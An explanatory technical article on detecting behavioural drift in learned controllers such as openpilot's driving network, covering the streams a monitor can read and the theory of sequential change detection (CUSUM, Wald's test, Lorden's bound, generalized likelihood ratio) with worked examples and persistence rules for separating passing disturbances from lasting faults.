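# Detecting drift in the behaviour of learned controllers with sequential tests

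## What is monitored during a run, and what counts as drift

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions at every step of a task, such as steering a car, moving a robot arm or balancing an unstable machine. A run is one continuous period of operation, up to its end or an intervention. The controller's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) stay fixed during a run, but its behaviour can still change. To detect such a change, engineers attach a monitor, a program that scores how unusual the behaviour looks at each step and raises an alarm when the scores give good evidence of a lasting change. This is a sequential test because the monitor repeats it after every new step.

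### A network that steers a car

openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, contains a controller of this kind, which runs 20 times a second. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe its two parts. One network condenses the images from a narrow and a wide camera into features. A smaller network takes the features of the last two seconds and puts out a planned path together with the next action, which is how sharply to turn and how hard to speed up or slow down. In the versions that 500 users drove for about two months, the network's output controlled the steering directly, while a conventional cruise control handled speed.

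At 20 steps a second, each step lasts 50 milliseconds and an hour of driving contains 72,000 steps. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 1.5 metres between actions.

comma.ai has since moved the training of the smaller network into a learned simulator, a network that generates driving video in response to the controller's actions. Its 2026 release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, list the disturbances that the company injects there, among them steering lag, wrong compensation for that lag, and sideways acceleration. A controller with this training should absorb a fair amount of each, so a change in the car need not become a change in how well it drives.

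### Why behaviour changes when the weights do not

The machinery is one source of change. A car takes time to reach the sideways acceleration that openpilot commands, and according to the earlier release notes *openpilot 0.9.9*, this lag differs even between two cars of the same model. The driving network relies on an accurate value for the lag. If the lag grew during a run, the car would follow a different path in response to the same commands.

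Sensors can degrade too, and a monitor's alarm can come too late to be of use. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, moved its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system, to the stage that often precedes a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's account of crashes in which glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras. Tesla's software includes a detector for this condition, but in nine crashes it either missed the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* reports the agency's statement that drivers did not have enough time to react. A later Tesla update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. The investigation is not a finding of defect, and a list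 of crashes doesn't show how often the detector worked in time.

The conditions a controller operates in can also drift. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) distinguish this gradual change from sudden shifts. They give the example of a delivery drone whose actuators slowly wear out until a learned model of its flight becomes dangerously inaccurate. They also note that researchers have no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution", the usual term for data unlike the training data, and often leave its meaning implicit.

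Feedback makes all of this harder to monitor in a controller than in, say, an image classifier. The controller's action moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. A small steering error puts the car slightly off its usual line, where the images differ a little from those in training, and that difference can lead to a larger error. Goff and colleagues measured how much this feedback matters by comparing a network trained only on recorded human driving with two networks trained on the consequences of their own actions in simulators.

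| Training | Average path error on recordings | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Own driving, simulator built by re-projecting real images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Own driving, learned simulator | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The network with the lowest error on recordings was by far the worst once its own actions moved the car. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap for other driving networks in *Lao Siji*. DrivoR, the planner with the best score on one benchmark of recorded driving, scored zero in 217 of 433 scenes when it had to drive through them. The researchers also tested a shipped openpilot model, and its plan "decays toward a stop in closed loop", where each plan affects the next image. They ran that model through their own software layer in scenes reconstructed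 from camera footage, so the test may have caused part of the fault. Even so, the result is a fair example of drift with fixed weights.

Because of feedback, recordings of human driving are a poor guide to which scores are normal, so a monitor's threshold should come from runs in which the controller itself was driving. Feedback also makes successive scores dependent, since one odd step makes the next more likely to be odd. Many standard statistical guarantees assume independence, so they may not hold for these scores.

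### The streams a monitor can read

Actions are the easiest stream to record. A monitor can compare recent steering commands with those from calibration runs, which are normal or successful runs recorded earlier. This monitor will miss a fault that has not yet affected the steering. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) give the example of an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A degrading camera makes the images grainier but should not change the distribution of the system's outputs, whereas a new runway changes both. They therefore place separate monitors on the inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and use the pattern of alarms to diagnose the cause. Monitoring actions alone can also miss a command that is normal in general but wrong for the location, such as steering straight ahead, which is the most common command on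 a motorway but disastrous in a bend.

The order in which a controller encounters situations can also help reveal drift. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) treats this sequence as a string of symbols and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a recent string into an older one. If the controller and its environment were both deterministic, any new sequence from the same starting point would indicate a change in the environment. When either is random, identical conditions can produce different sequences, so the monitor needs a rule for how much difference counts as drift.

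Many controllers also output a spread of possible actions. The openpilot network produces five candidate paths, each with an uncertainty estimate, so a monitor could track how far the paths diverge and how uncertain each one is. But networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs, as Sinha and colleagues point out for image classifiers, so a narrow spread doesn't mean the controller is right. A wide spread can also be harmless, for instance when a driver could equally well pass an obstacle on either side.

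A prediction error is the difference between what happened and what a model predicted. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a small drone. Someone who knows how much charge the drone should have left at a given place can read its battery and suspect a fault if the gap is large. A single expected value doesn't show how large a gap must be to be unusual, so they learn a distribution, which gives the probability of the observed reading. In the car, the matching quantity would be the gap between predicted and achieved sideways acceleration. Such a monitor cannot detect changes in anything its model does not predict. If the model keeps learning during the run, it may also adapt to a slow change, so that the error never grows.

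Rewards are numbers that designers use to score a controller during training. When available, they are the closest measure of what people care about. But they are unavailable on public roads, and in many tasks they arrive only at the end. Lee and Shim list late detection and instability under sparse rewards among the drawbacks of existing methods. A badly chosen reward can also hide a failure. In one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, the shipped openpilot model completed about a fifth of the average route, yet it had the best collision-avoidance score of seven controllers, 0.819, mainly because it kept stalling.

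Internal activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, may change before any action does. They may also change without ever affecting an action, which causes alarms when behaviour has not changed. They also lack any information the network has discarded. For example, during training comma.ai limits the features that pass from the first openpilot network to the second to roughly 700 bits, so a monitor placed after that point cannot use image information that the first network discarded.

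### Four shapes of departure

In any stream, the score tends to follow one of a few patterns. A spike lasts a single step of 50 milliseconds and might come from a reflection on the windscreen. A burst lasts longer, as when two seconds of low sun between buildings keep the score high for 40 steps before it returns to normal. A burst that ends by itself without harm is a transient disturbance. In an abrupt lasting shift, the score jumps and stays up, as it does when mud lands on the lens. In a slow ramp, the score rises gradually as fog thickens or an actuator wears, and no single step looks remarkable.

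The last two are sustained changes, which persist or grow until someone or something intervenes. A monitor can ignore a spike by waiting one more step. A burst and a lasting shift are harder to tell apart, because they can be identical for the first 40 steps of the example above, and no calculation on those steps alone will separate them. A ramp is hard to detect because each score is unremarkable on its own and the change shows only as the scores accumulate. This is the reason to use tests such as CUSUM (the cumulative-sum test), which add up small pieces of evidence.

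### Onset, alarm and delay

The onset is the step at which the behaviour, or the condition that alters it, changes. These can happen at different times, since fog may gather for a minute before the steering gets worse, so researchers have to state which one they mean. An alarm before any onset is a false alarm. So is an alarm during a harmless burst, if the monitor is meant to catch sustained change. A missed detection is a sustained change that causes the run to end, or continues until it ends, without an alarm. The detection delay is the time from onset to alarm.

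Suppose the lens clouds at step 4,000 and the alarm comes at step 4,030. The delay is 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, during which the car, moving at 30 metres per second, travels 45 metres. Whether the alarm is fast enough depends on the time budget, which is the time between onset and the last moment when intervention can still prevent harm.

At this decision rate, if an alarm sounds whenever the score passes a level that normal driving exceeds at one step in 1,000, the driver will hear about 72 false alarms an hour. The average run length, which is the mean number of steps between false alarms when nothing has changed, is then 1,000. It would have to be 72,000 to limit false alarms to one an hour.

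Published detection delays are not always measured in the same units. In a test where the camera began to degrade at a known moment, Hindy and colleagues report an average delay of 14.92 iterations before their alarm, against 38.10 for a competing method. Their method is designed for repeated episodes, such as one taxi run after another, so these figures can't be read as counts of 50-millisecond control steps.

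### Unusual, inconsistent, unsafe

A monitor that works perfectly by these definitions may still raise an alarm about something harmless. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass without retraining it. They ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps for each setting.

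They measured how unusual each run was by estimating how probable its path would be among paths from the training environment. For safety they used the smallest remaining distance from either limit, 12 degrees of tilt or 2.4 units from the centre of the track:

margin = the minimum, over the 20 steps, of min(12 − |tilt|, 2.4 − |position|)

A positive margin means that the system stayed within both limits throughout. In many settings, the probability of the path fell sharply while the margin stayed high. On average, the controller handled changes in the pole's mass, but it did worse as gravity rose and within a certain range of pole lengths. Some unfamiliar conditions led to failure but many did not, and the path's probability was a poor predictor of which would.

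The experiment is small, and 20 steps leave little time for a slow failure to develop. The margin is also crude because its formula mixes degrees with units of track. Even with the cart in the centre, tilt has no effect on the margin until the pole leans more than 9.6 degrees. But a separate measure, the number of steps survived, supports the same interpretation, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that unusual means unsafe.

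Inconsistency is a third finding, separate from the other two. A controller is inconsistent when its successive outputs disagree, for example when the steering network's planned path differs from the one it planned a moment ago for the same stretch of road. Any of the three can occur without the others. Snow on the verges is unusual, but the car may steer through it steadily and well. A plan that flickers between the left and right side of a distant cone is inconsistent, but it still has plenty of time to settle. In strong glare, a network may plan the same smooth path at every step, even though that path leads straight into a stationary lorry.

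Lin and colleagues conclude that monitors should predict violations of a safety limit directly. But their own monitor assumes error-free knowledge of the map, the obstacles and the vehicle's state, which a car with a blinded camera lacks. Scores for unusual or inconsistent behaviour can be computed without most of that knowledge, which is a good reason to keep using them even though they are less closely connected with harm.

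### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical theory can establish the shortest possible detection delay for a given rate of false alarms, provided that the scores satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Tests with a proven limit on false alarms often need weaker assumptions, but that limit doesn't guarantee fast detection. In simulation, experimenters can measure the delay exactly because they choose when the disturbance begins, but they test only the disturbances they thought to include. Robot trials add real sensors, friction and clutter, but the exact onset is usually unknown, so a person must judge it from the recording, if anyone marks it at all. Only studies that follow events after the alarm, through to a fallback controller or a human taking over, can show whether the alarm prevents harm.

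## Theory: how sequential tests trade false alarms against delay

The simplest monitor compares each score with a fixed level and raises an alarm the first time a score exceeds it. The trouble is that it makes this comparison 72,000 times an hour. If a normal score exceeds the level with probability p, and the scores are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

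With p = 0.001, which would be strict for a single test, the probability of at least one false alarm is 10% after five seconds and 63% after 50. The average run length is 1/p, so an engineer who wants an average of 100,000 steps between false alarms, or 83 minutes, needs p = 0.00001.

For example, suppose that normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A normal score then exceeds 4.26 once in 100,000 steps on average. If mud on the lens permanently raises the mean by one standard deviation, each score has a probability of about 0.00055 of exceeding 4.26, so the alarm takes about 1,800 steps on average, or a minute and a half. False alarms are also still frequent with an average run length of 83 minutes. Because they come at irregular times, about half of all hours would contain at least one.

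The rule is slow because it discards every score below the alarm level. Twenty scores in a row with an average of 1 would be very unusual in normal running, even though none is remarkable alone. Early control charts for factories, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s and 1930s, could use this by averaging fixed blocks of measurements. With blocks of 20 scores, an alarm level of 0.79 for the block average also gives a run length of 100,000 steps. It detects the one-standard-deviation shift in about 24 steps if the shift begins with a new block, but in about 32 if it begins halfway through one. Flammia, Khitrin and colleagues (2026) reject fixed blocks because they allow decisions only at the end of a block, in *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection*, a study of drifting calibration in quantum computers. The tests below decide after every step.

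### How much evidence one score carries

Let f0 be the probability density of a normal score and f1 the density after the change. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is

l = log[f1(x) / f0(x)]

with natural logarithms here and throughout. It is positive when the score is more probable under f1 and negative when it is more probable under f0. For independent scores the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and the sum of the l values measures the evidence in the whole sequence.

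In the Gaussian example, with a shift of δ standard deviations, the ratio works out as

l = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δ(x − δ/2)

For δ = 1, the log-likelihood ratio is x − 0.5, and its mean is −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* bases its whole treatment on this shift from a negative to a positive mean, which occurs for any two different distributions.

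### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald used these sums in the 1940s to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. His sequential probability ratio test adds up the l values until the total reaches an upper limit, where it accepts f1, or a lower limit, where it accepts f0. Between the limits it takes another observation. If α is the tolerable probability of accepting f1 wrongly and β that of accepting f0 wrongly, the limits are approximately

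upper = log[(1 − β)/α], lower = log[β/(1 − α)]

With α = 0.001, β = 0.01 and a shift of one standard deviation, the limits are 6.9 and −4.6. The total climbs by an average of 0.5 a step if the shift is present, so the test needs about 14 scores on average to confirm it. Ruling out a shift takes about 9. Both figures are slightly low because the total usually overshoots the limit a little. A test with a fixed number of scores and the same error rates would need 30. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent and identically distributed observations, no other test with these error rates has a smaller expected sample size under either hypothesis (recounted in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of this field by Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024).

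But this test is unsuitable for a monitor because it assumes that all the scores come from f0 or all from f1, whereas a controller may behave normally for an hour and then change. Suppose an engineer drops the lower limit and lets the sum run. If the lens clouds at step 4,000, the sum will have fallen to about −2,000 by then. Rising half a unit per step, it would need another 4,000 steps to get back to zero.

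### Page's cumulative sum

E. S. Page's solution, published in 1954, was to restart the test whenever the evidence favours normal behaviour. He put the lower limit at zero and began again from there each time the sum reached it. This is CUSUM, and it needs one line of arithmetic per step:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + l_t), with S_0 = 0

The alarm sounds when S_t reaches a threshold h. The table traces ten invented scores, with l = x − 0.5 and drift starting at step 5. The threshold of 4 keeps the example short but is much too low for real use, because normal scores would cause a false alarm about every 340 steps.

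| Step | Score x | l = x − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 (onset) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.4 (alarm) |

No score is higher than 2.1, so applying a threshold of 4.26 to each score separately would not have raised an alarm. The weak score at step 7 lowers the sum by only 0.3.

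Because the sum restarts at zero, S_t equals the largest total of l values over any stretch that ends at step t, or zero if every such total is negative. In effect, CUSUM compares every possible onset and keeps the one with the most evidence, while storing a single number. The change is estimated to begin just after the last zero. In the table, the last zero is at step 2, so the estimated onset is step 3, two steps before the true onset. Flammia and colleagues use this estimate to decide which past computations on a quantum device to discard and run again. After an intervention on a robot, an engineer could use it to decide which part of the recording to look at first.

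For a Gaussian shift of size δ, dividing the statistic by δ gives the form most engineers use, S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), where the slack k is half the shift the test is meant to find. Thresholds below refer to this form.

### Lorden's bound

Comparing CUSUM with every other possible rule requires a definition of "good". Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that, among tests with the same average run length, none has the smallest mean delay for every possible onset. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) avoided this problem by judging each test on its worst case, which is the longest mean delay over all onsets and all histories of scores before the onset. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at exactly zero when the change arrives.

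His result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the mean of the log-likelihood ratio after the change:

D = ∫ f1(x) log[f1(x) / f0(x)] dx

D is the average amount of evidence that each new score contributes once behaviour has changed. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and for the Gaussian shift it equals δ²/2. Among all tests with an average run length of at least γ, the smallest possible worst-case mean delay is approximately

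log(γ) / D

and CUSUM attains it. The approximation improves as γ grows.

The easier half of the proof starts with a sum of l values that begins at one fixed step and never restarts. In normal running, the likelihood ratio, which is e raised to that sum, has a mean of exactly 1 at every step, so the probability that the sum ever reaches h is at most e^(−h). CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new sum at every step and stopping when any of them reaches h. Lorden proved that the mean time to a false alarm is then at least e^h, so a threshold of log(γ) guarantees a mean run length of at least γ. After the change, the sum climbs by D a step and reaches the threshold in about log(γ)/D steps. The harder half of the proof shows that no other test can do better.

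Lorden's theorem applies only in the limit of very long run lengths. In 1986 George Moustakides removed that restriction by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every fixed bound on false alarms, as restated in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023).

The logarithmic growth of CUSUM's delay with run length is what matters most in practice. Raising the run length to 1,000,000 steps, or almost 14 hours, adds fewer than five steps to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation. With the single-score rule, the same change raises the delay from about 1,800 steps to about 11,400.

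The worst case is arguably a pessimistic standard. Albert Shiryaev's alternative, from 1963, treats the onset as random and assumes a constant probability of change at each step. It suits cases where someone knows how often lenses cloud or actuators fail. *Change Detection Algorithms* warns that implementing it requires a preliminary study of those rates. A new controller is unlikely to have the failure records for such a study.

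### A threshold for one false alarm in 100,000 steps

For γ = 100,000, log(γ) is 11.5. With a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5, so the bound gives a delay of 23 steps.

A threshold of 11.5 is higher than necessary, though. David Siegmund's approximation from 1985 gives a sharper figure. It treats the sum as a continuous random motion and then corrects for the jumps that real scores make past the threshold and past zero. If Δ is the mean score minus the slack, and b = h + 1.166, the mean time until the sum first reaches h is approximately

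(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

In normal running with a slack of 0.5, Δ is −0.5 and the expression is 2(e^b − b − 1). Setting this equal to 100,000 gives b = 10.82, and subtracting 1.166 gives h = 9.65, or about 9.7. After the shift, Δ is +0.5 and the expression is 2(b − 1) plus a negligible term, so the mean delay is about 20 steps. CUSUM therefore detects the shift in about one second, compared with a minute and a half for the single-score rule. The threshold of 11.5 would have given a delay of 23 steps and a run length of about 640,000, more than six times what the engineer asked for.

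Small shifts take much longer to detect, because D depends on the square of the shift. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, D is only 0.031, and Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 370 steps, or 18 seconds. With a slack of 0.125, the threshold is 31.0 and Siegmund's formula gives a mean delay of about 226 steps. The two results differ because Lorden's formula leaves out terms that matter less as γ grows but are still large at γ = 100,000 for so small a shift. When the slack matches the shift, Siegmund's formula reduces to (log(γD) − 1)/D, which includes those terms. It therefore gives the better estimate here, and 370 is best read as an order of magnitude.

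These figures assume a slack that suits the shift. The next table, calculated with Siegmund's formula, shows the mean delays in steps when the slack does not suit the shift. All three tests have an average run length of 100,000 steps.

| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Single score above 4.26 | CUSUM, slack 0.5, threshold 9.65 | CUSUM, slack 0.125, threshold 31.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33,600 | 1,740 | 226 |
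| 0.5 | 12,000 | 117 | 82 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 20 | 36 |
| 2 | 85 | 7 | 17 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 8 |

A CUSUM built for a large shift is slow to detect a small one. With slack 0.5, the sum still drifts downwards after a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, so an alarm requires a chance run of high scores. A CUSUM built for a small shift loses less time on a large one. In the last row, where the jump is four standard deviations, the single-score rule is as fast as any other, although the CUSUM entries there are rough because Siegmund's approximations are least reliable for large shifts. An engineer can run a CUSUM and the single-score rule together, with each threshold raised slightly to keep the combined false-alarm rate at the target.

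Unusually low scores may also indicate a problem, for example if a camera has frozen and every image becomes easy to predict. Page proposed a second sum to detect decreases. Using two sums doubles the number of false alarms, but the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the run length, so raising both thresholds to about 10.3 restores the run length of 100,000 steps and adds between one and two steps of delay.

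### A slow ramp

When fog thickens gradually, the shift in the mean score has no single size. Suppose the mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations per step and the monitor is the CUSUM with slack 0.5 and threshold 9.65. For the first 50 steps, the mean is below the slack and the sum stays near zero. The sum then grows by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, reaching about 0.005m² after m more steps. It reaches 9.65 at m = 44, so the alarm comes after about 94 steps, or 4.7 seconds, when the mean has risen by 0.94 standard deviations. This calculation ignores noise, which in practice holds the sum somewhat above zero at step 50, so the average alarm should come a few steps sooner.

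With a single-score level of 4.26, half of all runs would raise an alarm by about step 220, when the mean has risen by 2.2 standard deviations. If harm depends on how thick the fog is, and not just on how long ago it began to form, how far the mean has risen by the alarm matters more than the number of steps.

By a rough estimate, a test with the ramp's exact slope built in would gain little over the ordinary CUSUM. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) describes how to extend CUSUM's exact optimality to a much wider class of changing signals by measuring delay in accumulated Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of time. A ramp adds very little divergence at first, because for the first few seconds it looks almost exactly like normal running. After t steps the total is about 0.0001 × t³/6, which reaches 11.5, the amount Lorden's bound requires, at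 about step 88. Most of the delay therefore comes from the ramp itself.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

Engineers rarely know in advance how far a fault will move the score. *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests designing CUSUM for the smallest shift that matters, the most likely shift, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. It adds that the resulting test is optimal only for shifts of that size.

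An exponentially weighted average gives recent scores more weight and lets old ones fade:

g_t = (1 − w) g_{t−1} + w x_t

The alarm sounds when the average g_t exceeds a set level. With w = 0.05, a score loses half its weight in about 14 steps. In normal running the average has a standard deviation of √(w/(2 − w)), here 0.16. An alarm level of 4.26 times that, or 0.68, keeps the run length at 100,000 steps or more. After a shift of one standard deviation in the scores, the average climbs towards 1 and, ignoring noise, passes 0.68 in about 22 steps, which is nearly as fast as CUSUM.

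After a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, however, the average levels off at 0.25, and only exceptional noise will raise it to the alarm level of 0.68. A longer memory, w = 0.005, lowers the alarm level to 0.21. The small shift then takes about 380 steps to detect and the large one about 48. The weight w therefore plays much the same role as CUSUM's slack, and it still has to be chosen to suit the size of shift. With this weight, the average is slightly slower on the large shift than the CUSUM with slack 0.125, which detects it in about 36 steps. The average has the advantage of being easy to read as the recent level of the score.

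The generalized likelihood ratio removes the choice by estimating the shift from the data. At each step it tries every possible onset j and, for each, the shift that best explains the scores since then. In the Gaussian case the best shift is just their average, and the statistic is

G_t = max over j of (x_j + … + x_t)² / (2(t − j + 1))

In the ten-step trace above, G at step 10 is 4.41. The best onset is step 3, and the estimated shift is 1.05, close to the value of 1 used for the CUSUM in that example. Lorden showed in the same 1971 paper that a test of this kind reaches a delay of about log(γ)/D for every shift size, where D is the divergence for the shift that occurs. It needs a somewhat higher threshold than CUSUM because searching over many shifts gives noise more chances to cause a false alarm.

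G_t takes a lot of computation because it has no one-line recursion. The monitor must keep past scores and re-examine every possible onset at every step, which after an hour of driving means checking 72,000 candidates 20 times a second. To reduce the work, a monitor can search only the last thousand steps or so, at the risk of missing very small shifts, or it can run a handful of CUSUMs with different slacks instead. The CUSUMs seem more sensible for a controller with limited computing power. Based on the table above, even two seem enough to cover most of the range of shifts between a quarter of a standard deviation and two.

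### What the theorems assume

These results assume that f0 and f1 are known. For a learned controller, nobody knows f1 before the fault occurs, and f0 is estimated from calibration runs. An error in f0 is more serious than one in f1 because it changes the false-alarm rate. If the true mean of normal scores is 0.1 standard deviations higher than estimated, the average run length of the CUSUM with threshold 9.65 falls from 100,000 steps to about 18,000, or 15 minutes. An error of 0.2 standard deviations reduces it to 3 minutes. Underestimating the standard deviation by about a tenth shortens the run length roughly as much as the 0.1 error in the mean. Mild differences in weather or traffic could easily produce errors of this size.

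Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, observes that most research specifies the false-alarm rate at one given pre-change distribution f0. He also studies the reverse problem of specifying the detection delay for a given post-change distribution f1 and making false alarms as rare as possible. This second formulation suits a monitor when physics limits the detection delay and normal conditions vary.

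CUSUM's optimality result also assumes that the test uses the true log-likelihood ratio. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) replaces that ratio with an approximation. It gives a computable limit on the extra delay but explicitly does not claim that the resulting test is optimal. Most scores used in robotics are even further from a likelihood ratio. Feeding a distance or a prediction error into the CUSUM recursion gives a reasonable detector, but Moustakides's theorem does not cover it.

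A CUSUM can work without known distributions, but it detects changes more slowly if it must keep a proven limit on false alarms. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams Leveraging Unsupervised Model Errors*, train a predictive model on normal data alone and feed its errors to a CUSUM. Each step adds the squared deviation of the error from its normal mean, minus its normal variance and a slack. They clip the errors to a fixed range to limit the effect of isolated spikes, and prove a lower limit on the average run length that needs no formula for either distribution. Their threshold must be high enough for the worst distribution within the clipping range. For errors with unit variance, clipped at three standard deviations, their formula requires a threshold of about 3,700 to guarantee an average run length of 100,000 steps. With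 a slack of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation would then take more than 7,000 steps to detect, compared with 20 for a CUSUM that uses the right Gaussian distributions. An engineer could lower the threshold by calibrating it on recorded runs, but the proof would no longer apply. Boracchi (2024), in *Change Detection fundamentals and applications to learning in nonstationary environments*, adds that such calibration has to reproduce how the statistic evolves over time, which makes it harder than setting a threshold for isolated anomalies.

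Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos also assume in their main proofs that the errors are independent, arguing that a good predictive model captures the patterns in the data and leaves only noise. Feedback usually makes a controller's scores depend on one another, so a run of high scores is weaker evidence of drift than their sum implies.

Finally, the classical theory assumes a single, permanent change, so the sooner an alarm follows the change, the better. But if low sun raises the mean score by one standard deviation for only two seconds, the CUSUM with threshold 9.65 will on average sound an alarm after about one second.

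## Theory: telling a passing disturbance from a lasting change

The engineer wants an alarm when mud on the lens raises the score, but not when a two-second burst of low sun does. If both raise the score in the same way, any rule has the same probability of raising an alarm during the first two seconds in either case. An engineer who accepts an alarm on 5% of two-second bursts can therefore catch at most 5% of muddy lenses within two seconds.

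Slight differences between the two help less than one might hope. Say that low sun raises the mean score by one standard deviation and mud raises it by 1 + d. If the scores are independent, the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 gives the largest share of muddy lenses that any test can catch within n steps while alarming on 5% of bursts:

Φ(d√n − 1.645)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. After 40 steps, the best possible test detects 16% of muddy lenses if d is 0.1, 47% if d is 0.25 and 94% if d is 0.5.

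The limit applies to the signal the monitor reads, so the monitor has to wait unless it has a second source of information. The car's heading is one such source, because it affects glare but not mud. If the score stays high after the car has turned away from the sun, mud is much more likely than glare to be the cause.

### How long to wait

Computer engineers faced this problem long before learned controllers existed. A cosmic ray can flip one bit in a healthy memory chip, and a broken chip can produce the same error. Pizza, Strigini and colleagues (1998), in *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults*, point out that the error alone is not enough to decide whether the fault is permanent, so they use Bayes' rule. They start from how common each kind of fault is and update the probability of a permanent fault after every correct or incorrect result.

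Published ratios of transient to permanent faults in computers, they report, run from 4 to 1,000. Nobody has a comparable figure for driving networks, but the same arithmetic shows how much it would matter. Suppose that harmless bursts last 20 steps on average, with the same chance of ending at every step, and look just like lasting changes until they end. If bursts are R times as common as lasting changes, the odds that a burst still in progress after t steps is a lasting change are

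e^(t/20) / R

The odds become even after 28 steps (1.4 seconds) if R is 4, and after 138 steps (6.9 seconds) if R is 1,000. The wait is proportional to the typical length of a burst but grows only with the logarithm of R, so engineers should put more effort into measuring how long harmless bursts last than into counting them.

Even odds may not be the right threshold for acting. Pizza and colleagues separate the diagnosis from the decision because the harm from each error depends on the circumstances. Airlines replace many computer modules that the repair shop then finds healthy, but a spacecraft that discards healthy modules can run out of spares. If missing a lasting change is 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, stopping is justified once the probability of a lasting change exceeds 1%. With R at 100, the monitor would then have to react immediately to almost every burst.

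Their worked example assumes that a transient fault has usually gone by the next test. That is reasonable for a memory check but wrong for a camera that delivers an image every 50 milliseconds. Applied unchanged to a two-second burst, the calculation would count 40 high scores as 40 separate transient faults and classify the fault as permanent far too soon. They do say such cases need a fuller model.

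### Persistence rules and delay timers

Most engineers use a simpler rule that sounds the alarm only when the score has stayed above a threshold for k steps in a row. In chemical plants this rule is called an alarm delay timer, and researchers have used it on robots with a three-second delay.

Its false-alarm rate is easy to work out. Let p be the share of normal scores above the level, and let r be the probability that another high score follows a high one. Runs of high scores end at a rate of p(1 − r) per step, so they also begin at that rate, and a run that has begun reaches length k with probability r^(k−1). The mean number of steps between false alarms, counting one alarm per run, is therefore

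1 / [p(1 − r)r^(k−1)]

If the scores are independent, r equals p. With p = 0.05 and k = 4, false alarms then come about every 168,000 steps, or 2 hours 20 minutes. But if a high score is followed by another with probability r = 0.8, they come about every 195 steps, or 10 seconds, even though 5% of scores are still high overall. Reducing false alarms to one every 168,000 steps again would require k = 35. The monitor would then take at least 1.75 seconds to raise an alarm even if the camera went black, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover 52 metres in that time.

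Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to monitoring web services, recommends against making an alert wait until a fault has lasted a set time, for two reasons. First, the wait is just as long when the fault is severe. With a one-hour timer, a total outage triggers the alert no sooner than an error rate of 0.2%, and by then it has used up 140% of the errors allowed for a month. Second, a single moment of normal service resets the timer.

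A rule that needs m high scores among the last n is more forgiving. For independent scores the mean number of steps between false alarms is approximately

1 / [C · p^m · (1 − p)^(n−m+1)]

where C is the number of ways to choose m − 1 items from n − 1. Allowing two low scores, with four of six in place of four in a row, cuts the run length from 168,000 steps to about 19,000. Five of eight brings it back to about 112,000.

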